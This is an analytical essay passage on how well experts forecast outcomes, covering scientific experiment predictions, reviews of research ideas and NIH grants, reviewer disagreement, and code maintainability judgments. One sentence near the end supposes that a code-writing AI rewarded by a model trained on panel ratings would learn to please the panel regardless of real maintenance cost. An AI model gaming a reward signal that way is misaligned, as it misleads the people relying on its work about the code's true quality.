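The results of physical experiments also proved hard for experts to predict, even though controlled conditions, precise instruments and well-tested theories might make them much easier to predict than people and societies. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 tasks from 33 subfields of physics, biology and chemistry. Each task describes the set-up and measurements of a real experiment, from a paper that first appeared after March 2025, and asks for the result. A separate group of experts, three quarters of them with doctorates, answered about 20% correctly.

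| Type of question | Share of tasks | Experts' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of 3 or 4 described results | 40% | 26.5% |
| Describe the result in words | 32% | 22.1% |
| Give a number within an accepted range | 28% | 8.9% |

The number questions ask for a size. For example, one question about two devices that control light with a voltage asks how far the output of one drifts over 16 minutes, and answers between 7.2 and 8.8 decibels count as correct. The questions in words often ask for a direction, such as what happens to a beam of cold atoms when the laser power in the trap rises. More atoms come out, but their temperature hardly changes. Because the questions concern different experiments, the gap between 22.1% and 8.9% doesn't measure only how much harder sizes are to predict, but it is consistent with the overestimates in social science.

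The experts' weakest result is their 26.5% on multiple-choice questions, since random guessing among three or four options would score between 25% and 33%. Their 22.1% on questions that required a description in words is lower but much better evidence of foresight, because guessing would almost never produce a correct description. That score rises to 36% with partial credit for getting some of the required points.

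The one-fifth figure may understate how often scientists foresee their own results. Sehwag and colleagues aimed to write challenging questions, and reviewers made sure that the wrong options followed from reasonable assumptions. Published experiments probably also have more surprising results than experiments in general, since surprising results are easier to publish. A researcher planning an experiment has also often run a dozen similar ones.

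Some experts may also have scored lower because the questions fell outside their specialities. Sehwag and colleagues matched experts to subfields, but they list zoology among the backgrounds for both laser physics and particle physics. Accuracy was 26% in physics, 23% in biology and 9% in chemistry. The experts also answered every question a second time, after reading other specialists' summary of relevant earlier findings. Their accuracy rose from 20.25% to 20.99%, a gain of three tasks out of 405. Either a lack of background knowledge wasn't the main obstacle, or people seldom change an answer they have already given and defended.

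### Knowing which results are predictable

The experts in *SciPredict* were good at recognising which results they could predict. They rated each task from 1 (impossible to answer without running the experiment) to 5 (very feasible), and correctly answered about 5% of the tasks they rated 1 and about 80% of those they rated 5. A laboratory that relied on their predictions only for the highest-rated tasks would be wrong about one time in five, and it could spend its money on running the other experiments.

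The mix of question types can't explain a rise to 80%, because the experts' accuracy was below 30% on every type. The experts' feasibility ratings contain information about the tasks as well as about the person answering. Sehwag and colleagues gave the same tasks to 15 language models, all since superseded, whose accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%. The models' ratings of their own answers barely indicated which were right. But the models, like the experts, were more accurate on the tasks that the experts had rated as feasible.

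An expert's high feasibility rating can rest on a close precedent. One task asked for a ratio of two statistics from collisions between gold nuclei at STAR, a particle physics experiment. The expert recalled that an earlier phase of the same experiment had measured about 0.4, answered 0.4, and rated the task very feasible. The answer was correct, but at the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40. The expert knew little more from theory than that the ratio shouldn't exceed 1, so the answer came mainly from the earlier measurement. Someone judging a new research direction or an unusual design may have no precedent that close.

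The human sample is small for such a striking result. The percentages that Sehwag and colleagues give for the experts' degrees, fields and countries are all consistent with a group of 39 people, and the scores are consistent with one answer per task, with 82 of 405 correct. That makes about ten tasks per person, and seven physicists for 100 physics tasks. The overall accuracy of 20% is reasonably secure, give or take 4 points if the answers are independent. The 80% accuracy at the highest rating is less secure because it is based on fewer answers. If the experts got at least 5% of all the other tasks right, at most about a fifth of the tasks can have received the highest rating, since otherwise the total number of correct answers would exceed 82.

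| Answers with the highest rating | Correct | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 80 | 64 | 70% to 87% |

Even the lower end of the wider interval is far above 5%, so the experts' ratings are almost certainly informative. It is harder to say how informative, especially because the group is so small that a few well-calibrated people could account for much of the pattern.

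In other studies, confidence was a much weaker guide to accuracy. DellaVigna and Pope found that it predicted accuracy to some extent, mostly among non-experts. In the social science tournaments it had no relation to accuracy, and DellaVigna and Vivalt found that more confident forecasters were less accurate. The most likely explanation is that these studies mainly compare people with one another, while the ratings in *SciPredict* also compare tasks. Some people may simply be more confident than others, whatever they are forecasting. But when someone who usually hesitates says that one result is easy to predict, their rating may reflect something about the experiment.

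If so, a funding panel learns little by asking which of its five reviewers is surest about a proposal, and could learn more by asking each reviewer which of five proposals she feels able to judge. *SciPredict* gives some reason to expect that asking reviewers this second question would work for the results of a single experiment. It is harder to test whether people can also tell which long-run consequences they can foresee.

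## Research ideas and grant proposals judged before the work is done

Unlike the experts in *SciPredict*, who judged finished experiments, a reviewer of a research proposal sees only a plan. Someone still has to settle the details, do the work and deal with whatever goes wrong. Testing how well reviewers predict the results requires carrying out the plans regardless of their scores, which is expensive. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this for 43 research ideas in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*.

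### The ideas and their first scores

The ideas came from an earlier study by the same three researchers, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). All concerned prompting, or finding better ways to instruct a language model, for example so that it makes fewer factual mistakes. Forty-nine researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, wrote one idea each. Most came up with theirs on the spot. On average, the 49 placed their ideas in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so these were fairly ordinary ideas by competent people. The competing ideas came from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model since superseded. The system produced 4,000 ideas on each topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them. One of the three researchers who ran the study also picked a second set from its output by hand.

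The study removed some surface cues by putting every proposal in the same template and using a language model to rewrite them all in one style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right 50% of the time. Then 79 reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them. They rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.6 against 4.8) and about as feasible.

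The reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with their excitement scores and 0.73 with their novelty scores, but only 0.10 with their feasibility scores. They also agreed little with one another. When the researchers split each idea's reviewers into two halves, the second half agreed with the first about which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the same measure, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* reports 66.0% for a 2021 reviewer consistency experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and 71.9% for papers on language models submitted to ICLR, another conference, in 2024. Conference reviewers can see the results of the work, which probably explains much of the difference.

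### A hundred hours of work on each idea

For the second study, Si and colleagues recruited 66 researchers, 43 of whom finished. Each researcher chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them. Of the finished projects, 19 used a human idea and 24 used an AI idea. The researchers had three months, earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the test data, but not the proposed method. Only one person dropped out because of the idea itself, which was too vague to carry out.

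Each project produced working code and a four-page paper. A panel of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote four or five reviews of each project. The table compares their average scores with the first panel's scores for the same ideas and gives the correlation between the two within each group.

| Score | Human ideas, before → after | Correlation | AI ideas, before → after | Correlation |
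|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.08 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 0.21 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 0.02 | 6.00 → 4.12 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 0.16 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −0.09 |

The AI ideas lost 1.88 points for effectiveness, while the human ideas lost 0.05. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four scores and ended up below the human ideas on each. The human ideas' final lead may be due to chance, because it is not statistically significant when each project counts once. But a funder who had chosen the AI ideas for their higher initial scores would have gained nothing.

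The first panel's forecasts of effectiveness for human ideas were almost exactly right on average, yet they correlated at only 0.02 with the later scores. The reviewers knew roughly how well such ideas tend to work but had almost no ability to tell which ones would work better.

The later scores for effectiveness were also low in absolute terms. On the second panel's scale, 3 meant the method did about as well as existing ones, and 5 meant mixed results with small gains. The typical idea from either source therefore brought little improvement, and predicting this for every idea would have been roughly accurate.

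### What the reviewers overlooked

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' written comments by subject to see what had changed. The first panel often judged an idea on the assumption that it would work. One reviewer thought an idea exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements", which leaves open how likely that was. Such a reviewer is judging what success would be worth, but an idea's expected value also depends on its chance of success. Suppose one idea would be worth 9 points if it worked but has a 10% chance of working, while another would be worth 6 and has a 60% chance. If failures are worth nothing, the expected values are 0.9 and 3.6. A reviewer who assumes success would prefer the first idea, despite its lower expected value. The weak link between overall scores and feasibility suggests that many reviewers did something like this.

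Nearly all reviewers took the results into account once there were any. For example, one AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", was little better than asking the model to show empathy. The second panel also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, high computing costs and results that might not hold elsewhere, which the first panel had almost entirely overlooked. A careful reader could have found some of these flaws in the proposal, such as a plan to compare a new method only with very weak alternatives. But the first panel spent 32 minutes on each review, against 53 for the second, and had less to draw its attention to such problems.

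Other weaknesses appeared only when somebody tried to follow the plan. One AI idea called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Another, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", proposed having native speakers and cultural experts rate the model's output, a major reason for its high excitement score. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the rater instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human ratings. Researchers replaced a planned human evaluation in this way for six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ideas. These changes don't explain the overall result. Without those six, the AI ideas' average fall in effectiveness was 1.92 points, slightly more than with them included.

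### How much 43 projects can show

The correlations are imprecise. For the overall score, the 95% interval runs from −0.48 to 0.32 for AI ideas and from −0.32 to 0.57 for human ideas. The combined correlation is about 0.02, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.33. So the reviewers may have had a little foresight, but probably less than the average judge in the lens model studies of Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, whose correlation was 0.39.

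Noise in the scores accounts for part of the weak correlation. Each idea had about 2.3 reviews before the work and 4.2 afterwards. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k reviews when a single review has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.30, which is typical of the grant reviews discussed below, the two panels' averages have reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.64. If both panels judged the same underlying quality, their averages would correlate at √(0.50 × 0.64) = 0.57. Few reviews and inconsistent reviewers could therefore lower a perfect correlation to 0.57, but they are unlikely to lower it to 0.02.

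The fall in the AI ideas' scores is harder to attribute to small sample size, though chance did exaggerate it. The 24 AI ideas that people carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, against about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the first study, so some fall was likely anyway through regression to the mean. The 19 human ideas had started slightly below their group's average. If those differences were pure luck, they would account for about 0.75 points of the 1.83-point difference between the AI and human ideas' falls, leaving more than a point to explain.

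The second panel's scores are opinions too. The AI ideas lost a point for novelty, although trying an idea doesn't make it less original. Perhaps the reviewers saw from the details that the ideas resembled older work, or perhaps disappointing results made them less generous on every measure. Effectiveness is the best of the four outcome measures because the reviewers could base it on experimental results. But a short paper after three months doesn't show whether anyone will use the method five years later.

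Only one researcher carried out each idea, so nobody can separate the idea's quality from the researcher's skill. Because Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random, differences in skill should mostly add noise rather than favour the human or the AI ideas. Researchers spent 113 hours on the human ideas and 94 on the AI ideas, but reviewers rated the code as equally good and the projects as almost equally faithful to the original plans.

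### Choosing the better of two ideas

Experiments can settle which of two ideas works better, so asking that question avoids much of the trouble with opinions. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of methods from published AI papers. Each pair had been compared within a single paper on at least three benchmarks (standard tests), and the method that won on more of them counted as the better idea. For 45 pairs in natural-language processing, experts read summaries of both ideas without the results and chose the likely winner. The 25 experts were split evenly across five topics, and 68% of them had published on their topic.

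The majority of the five experts was right in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. The 95% interval runs from 35% to 63%, and should probably be wider because the same five people judged all the pairs on a topic. The experts may have been guessing, but this experiment alone doesn't rule out modest foresight. At the top of the interval, a judge who is right about 63% of pairs would give scores that have a correlation of about 0.40 with the outcomes, if scores and outcomes follow a normal distribution.

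The best individual experts did no better than luck would predict. When Wen and colleagues kept only the most accurate expert on each topic, accuracy rose to 60.0%, but they picked those experts using the same pairs on which they measured accuracy. Topics averaged nine pairs each, and with nine pairs, the best of five people tossing coins would be right about 69% of the time.

Agreement among the experts looks stronger than it is for a similar reason. On average, an expert agreed with the majority of the five 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare with 75.8% for decisions at NeurIPS in 2021. But each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so five people voting by coin toss would agree with their majority 69% of the time on average. The experts agreed only slightly more often than that, and this agreement didn't make them more accurate.

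The 45 pairs the experts judged may have been unusually hard. Wen and colleagues call them a "challenging" subset in one place, but elsewhere describe them only as a sample from five popular topics. Their own prediction system, a language model trained on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and given relevant papers to read, was right about 77% of all 1,585 test pairs but only 64.4% of these 45, which suggests that the 45 were harder than most. The system's accuracy on the full set also suggests that the experts' difficulty wasn't simply due to chance in the outcomes, because the descriptions contained enough information for the system to do much better than guessing. Its lead over the experts on the 45 pairs is less certain, since it amounts to seven pairs.

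Both ideas in a pair had also been good enough to appear in a paper, so the pairs probably included few of the hopeless ideas that reviewers might easily reject. Wen and colleagues removed ties, but a narrow win still counted as much as a large one. Researchers usually want their own method to win, so they may have spent more time adjusting it than adjusting its rivals. For these reasons, 48.9% is a poor estimate of how often experts can tell a promising project from a bad one. It is better evidence of how well they choose between two respectable methods, which research managers often have to do.

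Mathematical complexity was one feature that misled the experts. Wen and colleagues looked at pairs in which the more mathematical idea had lost and found that they often chose it anyway. This subset has fewer than 45 pairs, and anyone with even a slight preference for mathematics would do badly on it. Measuring the preference would also require the experts' accuracy on pairs in which the more mathematical idea won. If that accuracy is much higher, complexity is influencing the experts more than it should.

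### Grant scores and later citations

Funding agencies have far more data than these experiments provide. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to score applications, then turns the scores into percentiles, where 0 is the best. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* compares two apparently contradictory analyses of the same grants.

The first study covered more than 130,000 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants that review panels scored one standard deviation worse produced work with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer patents that drew on it. The study compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and adjusted for the applicants' past publications, career stage and institution. The panels therefore seem to have seen something in the proposals that the applicants' records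 didn't show.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations, a correlation of about 0.09. If one grant received more citations than the median and another received fewer, the first had the better score about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

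Both analyses can be right, because citations vary so much between grants. In the full data, the average grant earned 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A drop of 15% is about 44 citations, or less than a tenth of a standard deviation. An agency that funds a thousand grants would notice a 15% difference in total citations, but someone using the scores to predict which of two applications would be cited more would do hardly better than chance.

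The two analyses matter for different decisions, since scores can improve a large portfolio even if they are nearly useless for choosing between two strong applications for the last grant. Fang and colleagues suggest that panels could just identify the top 20% of applications and let NIH choose among them at random or by its own priorities. That would save reviewers' time but give up whatever small gain the finer scores provide.

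That gain may extend further down the range than Fang and colleagues conclude. They found that only grants with scores of 2 or better had significantly more citations than every group with worse scores, and inferred that panels can't distinguish among applications scored between 3 and 20. But there are about 5,000 grants at each percentile, and the standard deviation of citations in this group is about 600, so the difference between two neighbouring percentiles has a standard error of about 12 citations. The average difference in this range was 9.6 citations per percentile. A real difference of that size usually wouldn't be significant, so the lack of significant differences between neighbouring percentiles doesn't show that the scores are uninformative.

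Other features of the data could make the panels look better than they were. Fang and colleagues note that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while funding became more competitive. Newer grants therefore tended to have both better scores and more citations, whether or not the panels had any foresight. The first analysis avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same year, but the reanalysis couldn't adjust for it. Citations are also an imperfect measure of what NIH wants, since work on a treatment that helps patients may not be the most cited.

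Neither analysis includes rejected applications, and this range restriction may make the panels' foresight look weaker than it is. In the first analysis, about 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50, and among these, worse scores were associated with more citations. But NIH staff had presumably made exceptions for these applications because they had other strengths, so they are weak evidence of how the other low-scoring proposals would have turned out.

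### Disagreement between reviewers

Researchers often use the intraclass correlation to measure how far reviewers agree. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) cites values for a single reviewer of 0.17 to 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. With a reliability of 0.26, one reviewer's scores can't be expected to correlate with any outcome at more than √0.26 = 0.51, however well the outcome is measured. Reaching a reliability of 0.75, a common standard for good agreement, would take between 6 and 15 reviewers per application.

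Hesselberg and colleagues then analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders, where average reliability ranged from 0.50 to 0.65. Most applications had several reviewers, with an average of 4.7. If a single reviewer's reliability were 0.26, the average of 4.7 reviews would have a reliability of 0.62 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The Norwegian figures could therefore reflect the number of reviewers as much as the quality of their judgment.

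Hesselberg and colleagues also tested several popular explanations for disagreement, using predictions they had set out in advance. They expected reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject to agree more than general panel members, but the specialists disagreed slightly more. Reviewers with greater responsibility for an application, who were expected to read it in depth, agreed slightly more than the others. Stable tendencies of individual reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and differences between applications for 24.1%. More than half of the variation remained unexplained. Replacing a few eccentric reviewers would therefore do little to reduce disagreement, and Hesselberg and colleagues expect only small gains even from clearer criteria and more structured forms.

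Disagreement among reviewers can't by itself explain why NIH scores predict citations so weakly. An average score with a reliability of 0.62 could correlate with outcomes at up to 0.79, far above the observed 0.09. This maximum is lower among funded grants, because applications that all scored well differ less. But even reviewers who agreed perfectly would still have to predict which good projects would attract attention.

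Reviewers seem to agree more easily on bad proposals than on good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* measures how often pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding, using a hypothetical cut-off score of 2.0 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. The pairs agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones, and greater expertise made no difference. The position of the cut-off exaggerates this contrast, because scores of 1.8 and 2.2 count as disagreement while scores of 3.0 and 4.0 count as agreement. The actual gaps between scores were smaller among the strong applications. But a funder with money for only the best tenth has to choose among those applications, and a gap of 0.4 points can decide who gets a grant.

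## Code review and forecasts of maintenance cost

Programmers who review each other's code have an advantage over grant reviewers because the work already exists and they can read all of it. In most teams, a programmer proposes a change and a colleague approves it or asks for corrections before it goes into the shared program. The reviewer sees the new code, the author's explanation and usually the results of automatic tests. From these she can tell whether the code is readable, follows the team's conventions, and works in the cases that somebody thought to test.

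Other consequences appear only later. Users may run into a fault that no test covered. The next programmer may need two days for an addition that should take two hours, because the change made the code harder to follow. Even a change that works perfectly can add to technical debt, which is the extra future work a team takes on by choosing a quick solution over a cleaner one. Like a loan, technical debt has a principal (the work of cleaning up the code) and interest (the extra time each later change takes until someone does that work). If a clean-up would take 16 hours and the messy code adds two hours to every later change, the team recovers that time after eight changes. If it will make only three, it is better off leaving the code as it is.

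A reviewer can estimate how long a piece of code would take to fix by reading it, but the extra work its flaws will cause depends on how often people come back to it. SonarQube, a popular automatic code checker, estimates only the time needed for fixes. According to *Ghost Echoes Revealed* (Borg, Ezzouhri and Tornhill, 2024), the tool adds up the estimated time for fixing every broken rule in a file and divides the total by the estimated time for writing the file, at 0.06 days per line. A file of 300 lines counts as 18 days of work, so two days of fixes give a ratio of 11% and the third of five grades. The paper cites research in which these estimates of fixing time were generally too high, and in which the number of broken rules in a file had no correlation with the time developers took to resolve issues. A bad grade is therefore weak evidence that the next change will be slow.

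### Four systems built to one specification

To test whether anyone can forecast maintenance costs by reading code, researchers need several programs that do the same job, forecasts recorded in advance, and the same maintenance work on each program. Simula Research Laboratory in Norway ended up with all three. It wanted a web-based system to keep track of its own studies and paid four consultancies to each build one independently from the same specification. The systems, which Simula's researchers call A, B, C and D, cost from about €18,000 to about €61,000.

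Before anyone maintained the systems, two experienced Java consultants assessed the code separately, using criteria they chose themselves. Anda's *Assessment of Software System Evolvability* lists 11 characteristics they considered important, including simplicity, naming, comments and a sensible choice of classes (the units of a Java program). System A was satisfactory on all 11 and System D on eight. System B scored two points, counting half marks, and System C scored one.

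Anda also ranked the systems by standard code metrics for class size, coupling (how much classes depend on one another) and cohesion (how closely the parts of a class belong together). D came first, and C came last because it had large, complex classes. A and B were hard to rank against each other because B had better coupling, A had better cohesion, and nobody knew which mattered more.

After two years, Simula changed its web platform, and all four systems needed work. It hired six developers from Czech and Polish companies, chosen from a pool of 65 partly for their results on a programming test. Each developer connected a system to the new platform's data, replaced its login and added a new kind of report, then repeated the three tasks on a second system. The project cost about €50,000. Yamashita and Counsell (2012), in *Code smells as system-level indicators of maintainability*, used only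 the six cases from each developer's first system, because the work took about half as long the second time.

| System | Consultants' criteria met (of 11) | Lines of Java | Hours of work | Defects (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 8,205 | 57 and 110 | 18 and 12 |
| B | 2 | 26,662 | 131 | 21 |
| C | 1 | 5,768 | 64 and 54 | 12 and 7 |
| D | 8 | 9,942 | 63 | 10 |

System C, which did worst on the consultants' criteria, took the least work on average. System A, which met all of them, took more work than C and had more defects than either C or D.

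Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, measured the same project differently. A plug-in in the developers' programming software recorded how long they spent on each file, and the researchers used both rounds of work, adjusting for the faster second round. By this measure, C again took the least effort (17 hours) and B the most (39), but A took less (24) than D (28).

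The next table shows each assessment's ranking of the systems from easiest to hardest to maintain, and how many of the six pairs of systems are in the right order by each measure of effort. Guessing would get three right on average. Two of the assessments count code smells, which are patterns that programmers regard as signs of bad design.

| Assessment | Ranking | Pairs right, hours on first system | Pairs right, recorded time |
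|---|---|---|---|
| First consultant | A, D, C, B | 3 | 4 |
| Second consultant | A, D, B, C | 2 | 3 |
| Code metrics | D, A, B, C | 3 | 2 |
| Number of code smells | C, D, A, B | 6 | 5 |
| Code smells per line | B, C, D, A | 3 | 2 |
| Lines of Java, fewest first | C, A, D, B | 5 | 6 |

Neither the consultants nor the metrics did clearly better than guessing, but counting lines of code got almost every pair right. Counting code smells did equally well, probably because longer programs have more room for them. Dividing the number of smells by the length of the program made program B look the easiest to maintain, although it was the hardest.

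Yamashita and Counsell consider expert judgment the most accurate and versatile of the approaches, but their own comparison gives this only limited support. They sorted the four systems into three groups and report a kappa of 0.50 for the experts, 0.50 for the metrics and 0.75 for the number of code smells. These figures are the shares of systems placed in the right group. Corrected for chance, they are 0.20, 0.27 and 0.64. The experts' figure also depends on how one combines the judgments of two experts who disagreed about which system was worst. Yamashita and Counsell put B last, which turned out to be right. Anda's combined ranking put C last, and with that ranking the experts would have placed only one of the four systems correctly.

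A better argument for the consultants is that their forecast depended on the size of the changes. They wrote that small changes to C might be easy but that nobody could realistically extend it very far. They preferred A if the extensions were not too large, and D if they were. The three tasks that Simula needed were small or medium-sized, averaging between 6 and 26 hours each, so the consultants were right about C under the conditions that arose. Anda had also asked them to consider how the designs would work in a larger, longer-term project, which the maintenance didn't test. C might well have come last if Simula had wanted to double the size of the system.

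Reducing the consultants' judgment to a single ranking discarded this information. A design's value depends on what changes people will request as well as on who continues the work, so a reviewer who has to give one score must first guess which changes are coming. The two consultants disagreed about the worst system for a similar reason. One gave more weight to size and simplicity, which favoured C, and the other to object-oriented design principles, which favoured B.

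### How little four systems can show

The two developers who began with System A needed 57 and 110 hours for the same tasks. If only the faster one had worked on it, A would have come first, narrowly ahead of C and D, and each consultant would have had two more pairs of systems in the correct order. Developers differed about as much as most of the systems did, even though the researchers had chosen people of similar skill.

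A perfect ranking could also be luck. Four systems can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking has a 4% chance of being exactly right, and the chance that at least one of five random rankings is right is 19%. Yamashita and Counsell compared about that many assessments. The finding that size mattered has some further support, because B was more than twice as long as any other system and took by far the most work. But nearly all the evidence for that finding comes from B. Among A, C and D, which were closer in size, ranking by smells per line gave the correct order by hours of work.

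Sjoberg, Anda and Mockus (2012), in *Questioning software maintenance metrics*, compared a wider set of metrics with the maintenance effort on the same four systems, so their study doesn't enlarge the sample. The metrics were not consistent with one another, and only size and low cohesion were strongly associated with more effort.

### What code smells added

Sjøberg and colleagues partly avoided the problem of having only four systems by studying individual files. The developers modified 298 Java files, and the researchers tested whether 12 code smells helped explain how long the work on each file took. One smell, Feature Envy, is code that uses another class's data more than its own class's. Another, God Class, is a class that does too much of the program's work. Such smells are surface cues that a tool can count.

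The researchers fitted several formulas for effort, all of which took account of the developer, the system and whether it was the developer's first or second. The table gives adjusted R², the share of the variation in effort that each formula explains, with a deduction for the number of variables in it. (The effort is on a logarithmic scale, so that a few very slow files don't dominate.)

| Added to developer, system and round | Adjusted R² |
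|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 |
| 12 code smells | 0.36 |
| File size | 0.38 |
| File size and 12 code smells | 0.42 |
| File size and number of changes | 0.58 |
| File size, number of changes and 12 code smells | 0.58 |

Files with code smells took more time to maintain, but they were also about twice as long as files without any, and size alone explained slightly more of the effort than all 12 smells together. Once the formula included both file size and the number of changes developers made, no smell was associated with significantly more effort. Sjøberg and colleagues conclude that the smells are not needed to explain effort, and that teams may reduce effort more by keeping code short and avoiding repeated changes than by removing smells.

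This conclusion is a little too strong for forecasting. A reviewer can't use the number of changes, because it isn't known until the maintenance is over. Smells may also cause some of those changes. If a confusing file makes a developer try three solutions before one works, adjusting for the number of changes hides part of the smell's effect. A reviewer should instead compare the formula that uses file size alone, at 0.38, with the formula that adds the smells, at 0.42. By that comparison, the smells help slightly.

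It is hard to say which code smells help predict maintenance effort. Feature Envy was still associated with more effort at the usual 5% threshold after accounting for file size, but testing 12 smells at that threshold will produce at least one significant result by chance about half the time. Refused Bequest, where a class inherits features it doesn't need from another class, was associated with less effort. This result was stronger, but it too fails the stricter threshold for 12 tests (0.4%), and 17 of the 26 cases were in System A.

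Sjøberg and colleagues also note that these were the first major changes to fairly small systems. Smells might do more damage after years of hurried additions, as their effects accumulate. The plug-in also recorded time by file, so if a smell in one file slowed down work in another, it attributed the delay to the wrong file.

Even good advice about a single file can be wrong for the whole program. C and D had about the same total length, and C took less effort by both measures even though its files were twice as long on average. A reviewer reading C one file at a time might have recommended splitting almost every file, and the developers did complain that one huge class caused bugs and delays. Splitting a large class makes each part easier to read, but it gives the next developer more parts to find and connect.

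### Agreement among 70 professionals

Researchers can collect far more judgments if they don't wait for the maintenance to happen. For *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset*, Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner gathered 1,976 ratings from 70 developers, quality analysts and researchers. Raters saw one Java class at a time, from nine projects totaling 1.4 million lines. They rated their agreement with five statements about the code on a four-point scale, such as that it was easy to read, should be split up, or was maintainable overall. The final dataset covers 519 classes, each with at least three valid ratings.

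Schnappinger and colleagues compared the answers of each pair of people who had rated the same class. In 73% of pairs, the two differed on at least one of the five questions. This can happen even when people agree on most single questions. If disagreements were independent, two people who agreed on 77% of single questions would still differ on at least one of the five 73% of the time. More worryingly, in 17% of pairs the answers differed by an average of more than one point per question. In one pair, the two raters gave almost exactly opposite answers. The class they rated contained both simple and complicated code, with unhelpful names but good documentation, so each rater could find support for their answers.

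Raters from one of the companies disagreed this strongly in only 10% of pairs. They may know more about that kind of code or have learned the same preferences. Anda cites older studies in which experts who hadn't written the code agreed little about its quality, while members of a development team agreed well. People also seem to agree more easily about what they see than about what to do. In an experiment that Yamashita and Counsell describe, developers agreed best on whether code had simple smells, but little on whether to refactor it.

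Raters' judgments of maintainability correlated most strongly with how well they understood the code, at 0.80. This doesn't show that understandable code takes less effort to maintain, since the same person made both judgments from reading the same file. Schnappinger and colleagues define maintainability as the estimated future effort on a class, and they included some older releases so that others could later compare the estimates with the effort those classes actually required. Until someone makes that comparison, the dataset can show how much the raters agree but not how accurate their estimates are.

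Schnappinger and colleagues settled disagreements between raters with an algorithm that estimates how reliable each rater is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. The algorithm has no outside evidence of who is right, so it treats raters as reliable if they tend to agree with others. If most professionals wrongly dislike long files, it will give less weight to the few who don't.

Borg and colleagues used the resulting consensus to compare several automatic tools with the average human rater. One of their measures is F1, which combines precision (the share of files a judge calls maintainable that really are, according to the consensus) with recall (the share of all maintainable files that the judge finds):

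F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The average rater's F1 was 0.88, but someone who called every file maintainable without reading it would have scored the same. The consensus was that 78% of the files were maintainable, so that person would have a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 1. The raters' pairwise accuracy of 0.83 is better evidence that they could tell the files apart, though it is somewhat inflated because each rater's own answers helped to form the consensus.

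A machine-learning model trained on the consensus did better than the average rater, with an F1 of 0.95 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.97. It learned to predict what the panel would think of a file, which is useful for a company that wants consistent reviews. But the model would also have learned any mistake that the panel shared. A code-writing AI system rewarded by such a model would learn to write code that the panel likes, regardless of its maintenance cost.

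CodeScene, a commercial tool that combines 25 code smells into one score, was about as accurate as the model. Two of the three researchers work for the company that sells it. They also cite their own earlier research, which did measure outcomes and found that developers took 124% longer to change files with the worst scores than to change healthy ones. This effect is much larger than the Simula files would suggest. File size may explain some of it, because the worst files in a large program are often the longest.

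### Changes that maintainers had already merged

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a direct test of how stable approval is. Four maintainers (the people who decide which changes enter a project) from three well-known open-source Python projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI systems and 47 written by human programmers. The projects had merged (accepted into the program) the human changes years before. The maintainers weren't told which were which, although they might have guessed or remembered.

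The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the 47 human changes, and the small sample makes the 95% interval wide, from 54% to 80%. A change the project had already accepted therefore had roughly a one in three chance of rejection on a second review.

How much noise this implies depends on how many changes the reviewers accept in general. If they accept a share b of all such changes on each occasion, and accept a share q of those that passed the first time, kappa between the two occasions is:

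κ = (q − b) / (1 − b)

With q = 0.68, kappa is 0.54 if maintainers usually accept 30% of changes, 0.36 if they accept half, and 0.11 if they accept 64%. METR didn't measure how often maintainers accept changes in general, because its sample included no human-written changes that the projects had rejected.

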